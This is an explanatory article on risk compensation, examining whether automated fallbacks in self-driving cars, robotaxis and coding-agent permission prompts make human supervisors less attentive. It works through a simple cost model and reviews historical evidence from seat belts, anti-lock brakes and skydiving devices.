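# Risk compensation when automated fallbacks make it safe to ignore requests for help

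## Help requests, safe fallbacks and risk compensation

Some automated systems ask a person for help when they meet a situation they cannot handle, and stop or wait safely if nobody answers. For example, a car drives itself through slow motorway traffic at 60 km/h while the driver types a message on a phone. When the car approaches roadworks that its software cannot handle, it sounds a tone to alert the driver to take the wheel. The driver hears it but keeps typing to finish the sentence, and the warning gets louder. About ten seconds after the first tone, the car starts to brake, and a few seconds later it stops in its lane with its hazard lights on. Nobody is hurt, and the driver sends the message and drives on.

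The driver may have learned from this that ignoring the car has little consequence, and may respond more slowly to the next request. That would be risk compensation, which means taking less care because a protective measure has made carelessness less harmful. Here the protective measure is the automatic stop, and the care is the driver's readiness to respond. The same worry applies to staff who help driverless taxis remotely and to programmers who approve the actions of AI agents. All of these people can be called supervisors, since their job is to respond to the system's requests.

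### From request to fallback

The sequence is much the same in all these systems. The system detects that it has reached, or will soon reach, the limit of what it can handle. It sends a help request, which is any signal for a person to decide, approve or take control, and waits for an answer. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the system reaches its limit. If no one answers in time, the system carries out its fallback, meaning that it stops, waits or refuses the action on its own.

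In a car, the help request is a takeover request. UN Regulation No. 157 sets its timing for cars that can keep their lane without the driver's attention. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes the schedule. The car must escalate its warning within four seconds of the request. It may begin to stop no earlier than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or its automation has failed severely. Deceleration may not exceed 4 m/s². If a car doing 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) starts braking at ten seconds and brakes at that limit, it stops about 14 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, it stops after about 19 seconds, having travelled more than 500 metres since the request.

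When an automated car cannot continue and the driver has not taken over, the car brings itself to a stable stop. Engineers call this a minimal risk maneuver, and the state at the end of it the minimal risk condition. Despite the name, the maneuver may not be the least risky one available. Karakaya points out that nobody can know beforehand which one is, because that depends on what the surrounding drivers do. Some fallbacks also let the car keep moving. Eleven companies, including BMW and Volkswagen, have described a motorway system that can either slow to 80 km/h and carry on or stop in its lane.

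Takeover time is the time from the takeover request, or from a critical event if there was no request, to the driver's first deliberate control input. Researchers usually define that input as a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint's (2026) review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They don't count the hands returning to the wheel, because drivers do that partly by reflex and it shows little about whether they have understood the road ahead.

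### Who has to answer

The usual terms come from *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, three of which matter here. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when needed, even without a warning. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under defined conditions. The driver may attend to something else but must take over after an alert or an obvious malfunction. At Level 4, the car handles its own fallback, so nobody needs to take over to keep the risk down.

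The levels describe who is supposed to respond, but that person may not do so. SAE International says that a driver who fails to watch the road still has the role of driver "even while they are neglecting it".

The opening case belongs to Level 3. The previous edition of the standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), requires a Level 3 car to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. It allows the car to reach a minimal risk condition by itself in some circumstances, but the car "cannot guarantee" this in every case. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a car that would normally pull over to the shoulder but has a failure on a bridge without one. Regulation No. 157 requires an automatic stop, as does Japan for its Level 3 cars, but the Level 3 classification alone does not. A driver who has learned to rely on the stop in one Level 3 car could carry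 the habit into another that lacks it.

The definition of a safe stop is also disputed. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses a car that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. It can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in a lane of moving traffic, which may be the best it can do. But if "minimal risk condition" means whatever stop a given car can manage, then every car that reliably stops somewhere counts as Level 4, and Level 3 ceases to exist. The proposed remedy is a minimum requirement that the car stop outside the travel lane unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than its automation, prevents it. A car that stops in its lane beside an empty shoulder has reduced the danger but doesn't meet this requirement, though the typing driver, who got home unhurt, would probably not notice the difference.

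Carmakers have lately pulled back from Level 3. BMW's system, on sale since March 2024 for an extra 6,000 euros, let drivers do other things on motorways at up to 60 km/h. BMW decided to drop it from the 7 Series in 2026, and heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that the company cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Mercedes-Benz had already left its own system out of the 2026 S-Class, though WardsAuto reports that it is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Drivers could rely much less comfortably on the car stopping itself from that speed, in traffic moving that fast.

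### The same sequence without a driver

A robotaxi is a Level 4 car with no driver, so it sends its help requests to a remote worker. If a fire engine blocks the street and the car cannot determine whether it may cross the centre line, it stops and sends a question to the worker, who looks through the cameras and suggests a path. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* distinguishes this remote assistance from remote driving, in which the remote person steers and brakes. If no answer comes, the car stays where it is or finds somewhere to pull over. The wait mostly affects the passengers and the traffic behind, and hardly affects the remote worker.

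A coding agent is an AI program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Before deleting a folder, for example, it shows a permission prompt, which is a request for approval to run a command or change a file. The prompt often has no deadline, so the agent waits until the user responds. Its fallback is to do nothing, which is about as safe as a fallback can be, but the wait delays the work.

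### Silence, lateness and carelessness

A supervisor can fail to answer a request for help, answer late, or answer carelessly, and a fallback does not protect equally well against all three.

Silence is what designers built the fallback for. The driver keeps typing and the car stops.

An answer is late if it comes after the fallback has begun, or so close to it that the person has no time left to look around. A late answer can be worse than no answer. Karakaya counts a driver's intervention during the automatic stop as a negative event, in the same category as an accident, because the driver and the car may steer in opposite directions. But an answer can be slow without being late. A driver who spends eight of the ten available seconds checking the mirrors has used the time as intended.

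A person who answers carelessly responds in time but without adequately understanding the situation. The driver grabs the wheel and swerves into an occupied lane, or the programmer approves a command without reading it. The fallback offers little protection against such answers. Under Regulation No. 157, the driver can cancel the stop by steering firmly enough, or by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating. The car may block the input if it detects an imminent collision, but otherwise the driver has switched off the protection. Similarly, a command runs once the programmer approves it. Response times alone can't distinguish a quick careless answer from an alert one, so driving researchers also record harsh accelerations, near-collisions and crashes.

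### Telling risk compensation apart from its look-alikes

A missed request alone is not enough to tell why the person missed it. Risk compensation is one of several possible explanations. It means that the supervisor takes less care because of what he or she believes will happen if no answer comes. Karakaya cites the psychologist Ray Fuller's distinction between the objective risk, the risk a person estimates, and the risk a person feels. Only the last two can change behavior. Drivers can therefore take less care because they wrongly believe the car will stop by itself, but not because of an automatic stop they don't know about.

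A fairly clean test would give two groups of drivers the same car, requests and time budget, but tell one group that the car will stop if they do nothing and the other that it will not. If the first group responds more slowly or less often from the first request, their belief about the fallback is the likely cause.

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated often and rarely matters. It grows with the number of past requests, so it should be absent at the first one. It can affect people who know that ignoring a request is dangerous, and a new sound or fewer pointless requests should restore the response. People also respond less when they disbelieve a request. Liang and colleagues cite a finding that drivers can mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms. A driver who ignores such a request for this reason has misjudged whether help is needed. That is a different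 mistake from correctly judging that help is needed but relying on the car to handle the situation.

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and stakes justify. It overlaps with risk compensation, which is a proposed explanation for why attention fell, whether or not it fell too far. If a fallback really has become safer, a supervisor who checks less may be saving effort sensibly, so calling it complacency requires knowing how often the system fails and how much harm the failures do. If supervisors start checking more once they see the true failure record, their earlier trust was mistaken. Complacency can also occur without help requests, as when the driver of a Level 2 car stops watching the road.

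Overload means that a person has more requests and other work than they can handle in time. A remote worker may answer at once when one car is stuck but late when six are, even though the fallback is the same. Extra staff should fix overload but do little for risk compensation. However, an overloaded person has to leave something undone, and it makes sense to leave the request with the safest fallback. The two can therefore occur together, and a study would have to vary the workload and the fallback separately to tell them apart.

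Finally, some people are unable to respond. No reward, penalty or louder alarm will make a driver who has had a heart attack take the wheel. The car usually reacts to a missing response in the same way whatever the cause, so a record of automatic stops can include both medical emergencies and drivers who were finishing a text message. Footage from a cabin camera would make it possible to tell many of these cases apart. Sleep is harder to classify. A driver who dozes off because the car will stop anyway is unable to respond when the request comes, but the risk compensation happened earlier, when he decided it was fine to close his eyes.

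### The attention a system still needs

If fallbacks were perfect, it would not matter whether anyone answered a request for help. But actual fallbacks leave problems that someone still has to resolve competently. A car may be stopped in a live lane, traffic may be backed up behind a robotaxi, or an agent may have done no work since noon. The central question is whether better fallbacks make people less attentive when the system still needs their attention.

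Regulators are making the question more pressing for cars. Under new UN rules on automated driving, any car that relies on a driver would have to bring itself to a safe, controlled state if the driver fails to respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT. One part of the package, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them. Official figures may miss some of the harm these stops cause. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft's reporting rules, observed that they do not require a report when a car stops in an unsafe place or gets into conflicts with other traffic on the way there.

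Slower answers alone would not settle the question. In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers with more time generally took longer to respond and drove better once they had taken over, but outcomes got worse again when the time budget became unnecessarily long.

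## A model of how much attention a supervisor will pay

A supervisor who stays ready to respond has less attention for other work. The driver in the traffic jam has to keep some attention on the car while writing the message, and a programmer who reads every permission prompt gets less other work done. Whether a drop in attention is a problem depends on how this loss compares with the harm that attention prevents. A small illustrative model makes the comparison explicit. Its numbers are arbitrary, and nobody has fitted it to real supervisors.

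### The supervisor's choice

Suppose a supervisor chooses *a*, the probability of responding to a help request in time. Staying ready takes *ka*²/2 in effort, where *k* measures how tiring or inconvenient attention is. If the supervisor does not respond in time, they bear a loss *L*. In this model every timely response is a good one, so it does not cover the careless answers that a fallback cannot catch.

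Because *a* is squared, each equal increase in readiness takes more effort than the one before. With *k* = 10, going from never responding to responding 10% of the time takes 0.05 units of effort, while going from 90% to 100% takes 0.95. For example, a driver writing a message on a phone can easily glance up now and then, but can hardly be certain of never missing a tone.

The supervisor wants to keep the sum of expected loss and effort as small as possible:

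(1 − *a*)*L* + *ka*²/2

As *a* increases, the expected loss falls at the rate *L* and effort rises at the rate *ka*. The supervisor therefore increases attention until the two rates are equal, at *a* = *L*/*k*. If *L* is greater than *k*, the supervisor always responds.

Attention is thus proportional to the supervisor's stakes. If a fallback removes three quarters of the loss, the probability of a response falls by three quarters, even though the supervisor is neither bored nor confused about how the system works. But overload could cause the same fall by raising *k*. A driver with *k* = 10 and *L* = 8 responds 80% of the time. That drops to 20% if an automatic stop cuts *L* to 2, or if a difficult phone call raises *k* to 40. Changes in *k* probably matter a good deal, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, reports that complacency occurs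 when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention.

### Three cases

In all three cases below, *k* is 10. They differ in what a missed request costs and who bears the cost.

| What a missed request costs | Probability of a response | Expected harm | Effort | Harm plus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback: 8 to the supervisor | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Fallback: 2 to the supervisor | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
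| Fallback: 1 to the supervisor, 5 to other people | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.05 | 5.45 |

Without a fallback, the supervisor responds to eight requests in ten. Each missed request does 8 units of harm, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per request. The effort of staying ready makes up two thirds of the total loss.

Suppose the car can stop itself, so that the harm to the driver from a miss is only 2, for the delay and the fright. He now responds to two requests in ten. He misses four times as many requests, but each miss does a quarter of the harm, so the expected harm is still 1.6. If he had stayed as attentive as before, it would have fallen to 0.4. His reduced attention cancels all of the expected benefit, so the offset is 100%.

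The fallback cuts the driver's total cost from 4.8 to 1.8, because he spends less effort listening for the car. Someone who measured only harm would miss this and conclude that the fallback was useless. The driver has taken the benefit as free attention instead of safety, and since he bears all the harm and effort himself, it is hard to see why anyone should object. Researchers have studied seat belts and other safety devices to find out whether real offsets come anywhere near 100%.

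The exact tie at 1.6 comes from the choice of numbers. Expected harm is *L*(1 − *L*/*k*), which is greatest when *L* is half of *k*. A mediocre fallback that cuts the loss from 8 to 5 raises expected harm from 1.6 to 2.5, while an excellent one that cuts the loss to 1 lowers expected harm to 0.9. Either fallback leaves the driver better off. A company that gradually improved its fallback could see its safety record get worse before it got better, even if every driver behaved sensibly.

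In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) gets a similar result from a model of people who check AI-written drafts. The longer they look, the likelier they are to find an error, but each further minute helps less than the last. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and fixing it takes ten, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. While that holds, a worker who knows the true error rate lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts, however good the AI is. If the AI becomes ten times as accurate and checking is still worthwhile, the worker saves about 11.5 minutes per draft, but the finished work contains as many errors as before. With search processes other than the one assumed here, Lijo found that the rate of missed errors drifts as the AI improves.

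Paying less attention can still make decisions worse. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, judge decisions separately from the effort behind them, partly because outsiders can rarely observe that effort. In one of their examples, a clinician decides whether to treat a patient who may be at low risk, severely ill or likely to be harmed by the treatment. AI advice can make the clinician confident enough to skip further tests that would have led to better treatment decisions on average. In their model, advice can lower the average quality of decisions only when there are at least three possible conditions.

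### When other people bear the cost

The fallback in the last row of the table does 1 unit of harm to the driver and 5 to other people. The car might stop in its lane, delaying the traffic behind it and putting that traffic at some risk of a collision. A missed request does less harm than it would without a fallback, 6 instead of 8. But the driver considers only the harm to himself, so he responds to one request in ten. The expected harm is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and adding effort brings the total to 5.45, which is worse than having no fallback.

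The driver would not notice anything wrong, because his own cost has fallen from 4.8 to 0.95. The cost to other people has risen from zero to 4.5.

The same fallback would reduce the total if the driver cared about other people's losses as much as his own. He would then respond with probability 0.6, and the total would be 4.2, compared with 4.8 without a fallback. The fallback does net harm because he ignores most of the loss from a miss. If his own loss is 1, the net harm begins when other people's loss from a miss exceeds about 4.3.

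Real systems differ in who bears the burden of an unanswered request. An idle coding agent mostly affects the user who failed to approve its command, whereas a waiting robotaxi affects other people far more than the remote worker. Under the model, the robotaxi is therefore more concerning, even if both supervisors miss the same share of requests.

### A fallback that sometimes fails

The model has so far assumed that the fallback always works. Suppose instead that it fails with probability *q*. The supervisor's loss from a miss is 2 when the fallback works and 8 when it fails, the same as with no fallback. The average loss from a miss is then 2(1 − *q*) + 8*q*, or 2 + 6*q*.

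If *q* is 0.1, a miss causes an average harm of 2.6. A supervisor who knows this responds with probability 0.26, while one who believes the fallback never fails responds with probability 0.2. This mistake raises expected harm from 1.92 to 2.08 but reduces effort, so the total of harm and effort rises by only about 0.02.

The cost of an error grows with the square of the gap in attention, so a larger error is much more costly. If the fallback fails half the time, a well-informed supervisor responds with probability 0.5, at a total cost of 3.75. A supervisor who trusts the fallback completely still responds with probability 0.2, at a total cost of 4.2, and would be better off without the fallback if it failed more than 62.5% of the time. Well-informed supervisors who bear all the costs are never worse off for having a fallback, because they can always pay more attention.

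People can easily underestimate *q*. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back safely from a job along a line that was open to trains. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, although one safe walk was very little evidence that the next would be safe.

It takes a long run of successes to show that failures are rare. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule to AI drafts: after *n* successes without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A driver whose car has stopped itself safely ten times can rule out only failure rates above about 26%. Attentive drivers also see fewer of these stops. If the fallback fails one time in ten, a driver who responds to 80% of requests experiences a failure about once in 50 requests,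 while one who responds to 20% experiences a failure about once in every 12 or 13 and so learns sooner that the fallback can fail.

In Lijo's model, a worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are can save about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, yet lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors come back. A worker who trusts ten times too little loses only about seven minutes, so Lijo recommends erring towards distrust. The supervisor model here does not support that advice. Its effort curve has a different shape, which makes the loss from overestimating *q* by ten percentage points exactly equal to the loss from underestimating it by ten.

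Lijo used an AI reviewer to test the prediction about too much trust. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine financial figures. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when Lijo gave it the true rate. People who have to check hundreds of briefs may behave differently.

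### Self-insurance, self-protection and moral hazard

Economists studied much the same choice long before automated cars. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes two ways of dealing with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-insurance, such as a fire sprinkler, makes a loss smaller if it happens, while self-protection, such as a burglar alarm, makes the loss less likely. In the supervisor model, the fallback works like self-insurance and attention is self-protection. The fallback is closest to self-insurance when the supervisor chooses it, pays for it and bears the remaining losses.

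The blog Healthcare Economist gives Ehrlich and Becker's condition for the best amount of self-protection:

−*p*′(*e*)[*U*(*I* − *e*) − *U*(*I* − *L* − *e*)] = (1 − *p*)*U*′(*I* − *e*) + *pU*′(*I* − *L* − *e*)

Here *e* is the spending on protection, *p*(*e*) the probability of the loss, *p*′ the rate at which that probability changes with spending, *I* income and *U* the utility of money. The left side is the gain from making the loss slightly less likely. The right side is the utility given up through the extra spending, whether or not the loss happens. The supervisor's rule is a simpler version of this balance, with *L* on the left and *ka* on the right. In both, anything that narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one weakens the reason to prevent the bad one.

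Ordinary insurance narrows the gap too, since the insurer pays part of the loss. But Ehrlich and Becker point out that it can also encourage care, if people who take more care pay less for it. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, add that insurers would have to monitor and reward people's efforts, and think this rather unlikely for typical health insurance.

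The driver in the last row of the table has something like free insurance from the drivers behind him, who never agreed to cover his losses. If he had to pay them 5 for each missed request, he would respond with probability 0.6. Such a charge is at least feasible, because a car can record a missed request more easily than a health insurer can check whether someone exercises. Designers could also make the AI less reliable to keep people attentive, but the supervisor would then face more failures and have to make more effort.

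Moral hazard means taking more risk because somebody else bears part of the cost. The term covers the driver who leaves other people to bear a cost of 5, but not the driver who bears the whole cost of 2 himself, although he too is much less attentive than he would be without a fallback. Both drivers show risk compensation, but only the first gives other people a reason to interfere, because he imposes costs on them. The second may still need better information if he has misjudged how often the fallback fails.

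Even moral hazard may not be entirely wasteful. Ericson, Jaspersen and Sydnor (2025), in *Moral Hazard under Liquidity Constraints*, argue that when health insurance leads people who live hand to mouth to spend more on care, part of the extra spending is efficient, because insurance helps them finance it. *Risk Protection Value of Moral Hazard* notes that it remains unclear when the behavior changes caused by health insurance are bad for society. Both concern health insurance, so they bear on a driver's attention only by analogy, but they give reason not to treat every change in behavior as a loss.

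### When rare checking is the right amount

An investigator who learns that a driver ignored eight requests out of ten will probably call him complacent. The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this reasoning in 2000. Somebody with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, and the best way to divide their attention may be to check a reliable system only rarely. They will miss some failures even though they are doing everything right. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be "the fault of poor systems design".

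In the model, a missed request is far from proof of complacency. If the driver loses 2 when the fallback takes over, he gives exactly as much attention as the stakes justify when he ignores eight requests in ten, and would be complacent if he ignored nine. Even without a fallback, a driver who weighs everything correctly misses two in ten.

Applying this standard to real people requires a figure for the cost of attention, which is hard to measure. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best checking strategy for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and compared it with data from earlier experiments. Participants with constantly reliable automation used a more costly strategy than the other participants, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, which does not fit with growing complacency.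 The best strategy in that simulation was also the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the supervisor model attention should fall as *q* falls. The optimal strategy therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the costs.

Whether the driver is complacent also depends on whose costs count. When a miss leaves other people with a cost of 5, responding to one request in ten is best for him, but responding to six in ten would be best for everyone. If the costs to the people behind him count, he is complacent even though he calculated perfectly. Moray and Inagaki's argument clears him only if his own costs are the right measure. Even then, some of the responsibility lies with whoever designed a system in which a miss has so little cost for him.

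Aerossurance reports that the safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In the model, a supervisor who underestimates *q* has failed to perceive the risk, while one with a small *L* has accepted it. Better information about failures would help only the first supervisor, because the second already knows the risk.

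### What the model omits

The supervisor in the model responds immediately when the stakes change, but real drivers may keep their old habits after the stakes have risen. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans, so *a* = 1 is probably unattainable however large the loss.

The model also covers only one request, although how people respond today can affect how well they respond next year. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) examines an organization whose staff work alongside an automatic checker. As the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organization invests less in skill. When the checker breaks down, the staff may catch fewer errors than they once would have. This result assumes that human skill still helps while the checker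 works. If an agent makes repeated requests and learns from the answers, it also loses a chance to learn each time a request goes unanswered.

A sense of duty can keep people attentive when they have little to lose. If responding is worth an extra *D* to supervisors because they consider it their job, their probability of responding becomes (*L* + *D*)/*k*. With *L* = 1 and *D* = 5, that probability is 0.6, the same as if they counted the other people's loss as their own. A remote worker who is proud of clearing stuck cars quickly may need no further incentive.

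Blame can make a worker more or less likely to respond. An employer who records every missed request gives staff a reason to answer. But a worker who suggests a path that leads to a crash may be blamed, while nobody blames the worker if the car waits. If a worker loses 2 by missing a request but expects to lose 1 through blame by answering, the net incentive to respond is 1 instead of 2, and the probability of a response falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

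Finally, supervisors may not be able to see the consequences of a slow response. A programmer who comes back to an idle agent can tell that the afternoon's work is missing. But a driver whose car has stopped in its lane may never learn that a motorcyclist far behind had to brake hard, and a remote worker looking through a robotaxi's cameras may not see the ambulance stuck two streets away. These supervisors might respond too slowly even if they care a great deal about others.

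## How people responded to earlier safety devices

Researchers looked for risk compensation in car safety equipment long before cars could request help from their drivers. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a literature review by Vrolix (2006), traces the idea to 1970, when Lave and Weber pointed out that a driver in a safer car could give up some of the extra safety to arrive sooner.

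Measuring the offset requires knowing how much a device would have helped if people had not changed their behavior. Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, gives the example of a guardrail whose new design should make drivers who hit it 10% less likely to die. If the risk falls by only 6%, the offset is 40%. Researchers can count the actual deaths, but they have to estimate the expected number with a model, and most disputes about offsets are about that model.

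### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

The US government made several safety features mandatory for new cars in the mid to late 1960s. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman examined whether these rules had saved lives in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* and a journal article, both published in 1975. Using US accident data from 1947 to 1972, he estimated how the death rate before the rules had depended on alcohol, speed, income, the cost of accidents, the number of young drivers and a trend over time. He then used that relationship to project deaths for the years after the rules began and compared the projection with the deaths that occurred.

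Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confident conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate". He also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents with property damage had become more common. He attributed these changes to drivers in safer cars driving faster or more recklessly. The new equipment, such as padded instrument panels, still left drivers safer than before but did not protect pedestrians.

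Peltzman arrived at his behavioral explanation without observing anyone driving. *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, recounts that his research assistant first failed to find any benefit from the rules, and that the explanation came out of further investigation. But a benefit can also seem to be missing because the projection of what would have happened without the rules is wrong.

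Several researchers disputed Peltzman's estimate that changes in driving behaviour fully offset the benefits of car safety regulation. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that other studies had found large reductions in occupant deaths from seat belts and the federal standards. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data to 1981 and accounted for truck traffic, car weight and the share of driving on rural roads and limited-access highways. It found some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but far too little to cancel the lives saved inside cars. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman's estimate is unreliable because the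 offset fell from 100% to almost nothing when the data improved.

### Seat belt laws

Seat belt laws offer a better test because they change one thing on a known date. Vrolix cites estimates that a belt makes people in the front seats 40–50% less likely to die. Britain's law took effect on 31 January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin analyzed monthly casualties up to the end of 1984. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. If all three percentages apply to deaths, the law would have increased total deaths only if pedestrians and cyclists made up well over 60% of the people killed in these groups. Harvey and Durbin had less than two years of data after the law, and they left open whether risk compensation or something else had caused the increases.

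Evans and Graham found a similar pattern in data from all 50 US states for 1975–1987. Seat belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. So belt wearers kept the benefit, and any offset fell on people outside the car. Garbacz, who had found almost no offset in Peltzman's data, later found signs of one in seat belt data from New Zealand and the United States.

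More deaths among cyclists are at best indirect evidence of careless driving. When researchers watched drivers in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia before and after Newfoundland introduced its seat belt law, they found no sign of compensation in speeds or following distances. A Dutch experiment on real roads did find compensation. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* reports that when the experimenter asked people who habitually refused belts to wear one, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later than they did unbelted. Both results can be right, because people who have always refused belts may feel a large difference when they put one on, while most drivers hardly notice theirs.

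### Wilde's risk homeostasis theory

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, who had left the size of the offset open. According to Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior to keep the risk they perceive close to it. If a road becomes safer, they drive faster or pay less attention until the risk returns to the target. Under this theory, a safety measure has no lasting effect on risk unless it changes the target, so the long-run offset is close to 100%.

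Wilde's favorite example was Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once and returned to their earlier levels within about a year. Wilde took this to mean that drivers had felt more at risk than they wanted to, and relaxed as the new side became familiar. But people can be careful when something feels dangerous without aiming for a fixed level of risk.

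Wilde's theory is also hard to test. In the ILO Encyclopaedia's (2011) account, it concerns accidents per hour spent on the road. If better roads let people drive at 90 km/h instead of 60 km/h with the same risk per hour, the risk per kilometre falls by a third, so a falling death rate per kilometre does not refute the theory. Wilde's supporters have used other measures. *Risk Homeostasis* (Napier, Findley and Self, 2020) cites a 1988 comparison in which traffic killed about as large a share of the US population as in 1925, although deaths per mile had fallen. It could be a coincidence that safer driving and the increase in driving roughly cancelled out.

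Critics such as the traffic researcher Rune Elvik object that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their target levels of risk or how anyone could measure them. Without a measured target, a supporter of the theory can explain almost any accident record by saying that the target had moved. Evans and Graham rejected the theory because car occupants benefited from seat belts about as much as engineers had predicted. Most researchers nevertheless accept the weaker claim that road users adapt to some safety measures.

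### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. In 1938, Gibson and Crooks predicted that better brakes would not make driving safer, because drivers would learn how quickly they could stop and keep the same relative safety margin as before.

Researchers in Munich tested for risk compensation by randomly assigning drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so that cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data in 1981–1983 and studied driving behavior and attitudes in 1985–1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe the brakes made them under certain conditions. The finding about attention is particularly relevant to help requests, since most other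 studies of compensation look at speed or accidents and cannot detect a lapse of attention that doesn't cause an accident.

In Oslo, researchers filmed 213 taxis on their way to the airport and questioned the drivers when they arrived. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front at shorter time gaps. They were no faster, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their speed. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often. The brakes were not assigned at random, so differences in the drivers' backgrounds or in other features of the cars could explain the lower seat belt use and might also explain the shorter gaps.

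Anti-lock brakes can also prevent fewer accidents than expected for reasons other than risk compensation. The British research organization TRL found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the brakes worked. This may be because younger men are physically better able to press the pedal as hard as the system requires. In crash data from five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to hit the car in front on wet roads, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops more sharply is harder for the next driver to avoid, so this increase can happen without any change in how people drive.

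### Skydivers whose parachutes open by themselves

A seat belt protects attentive and inattentive drivers alike. A skydiver's automatic activation device is closer to a car's safe stop, because it acts only when the person has not. The device opens the reserve parachute if the skydiver passes a preset altitude while still falling so fast that the main parachute cannot be open.

Napier and colleagues studied what happened in the United States after the Cypres, a popular device of this kind, went on sale in 1991.

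| Year | Cypres units (thousands) | Saves by the Cypres | Deaths: parachute opened too late or not at all | Landing deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 0.11 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 30 |
| 1992 | 0.83 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 27 |
| 1993 | 3.17 | 1 | 7 | 10 | 41 |
| 1994 | 6.49 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 30 |
| 1995 | 9.89 | 17 | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| 1996 | 14.19 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 39 |
| 1997 | 17.99 | 20 | 2 | 11 | 31 |
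| 1998 | 21.7 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 46 |

Deaths from failing to open a parachute in time fell from 14 to none, while landing deaths rose from 3 to 18. (The paper's text gives 36 landing deaths for 1998, but its percentages fit 18.) Many landing deaths involve fast turns close to the ground under a working parachute. Napier and colleagues conclude that skydivers who felt safer took new risks on landing, so deaths shifted to landings and the total stayed about the same.

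The data support this only weakly. The correlation between the device's saves and landing deaths is 0.45 over eight years, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in four with so few years of data. Napier and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not prove causation. Between 1991–1993 and 1996–1998, deaths from unopened parachutes fell by an average of 7 a year but landing deaths rose by 11, so something besides compensation probably contributed. More people may have been jumping, or they may have bought faster parachutes for reasons unrelated to the device, which does not protect jumpers who land badly.

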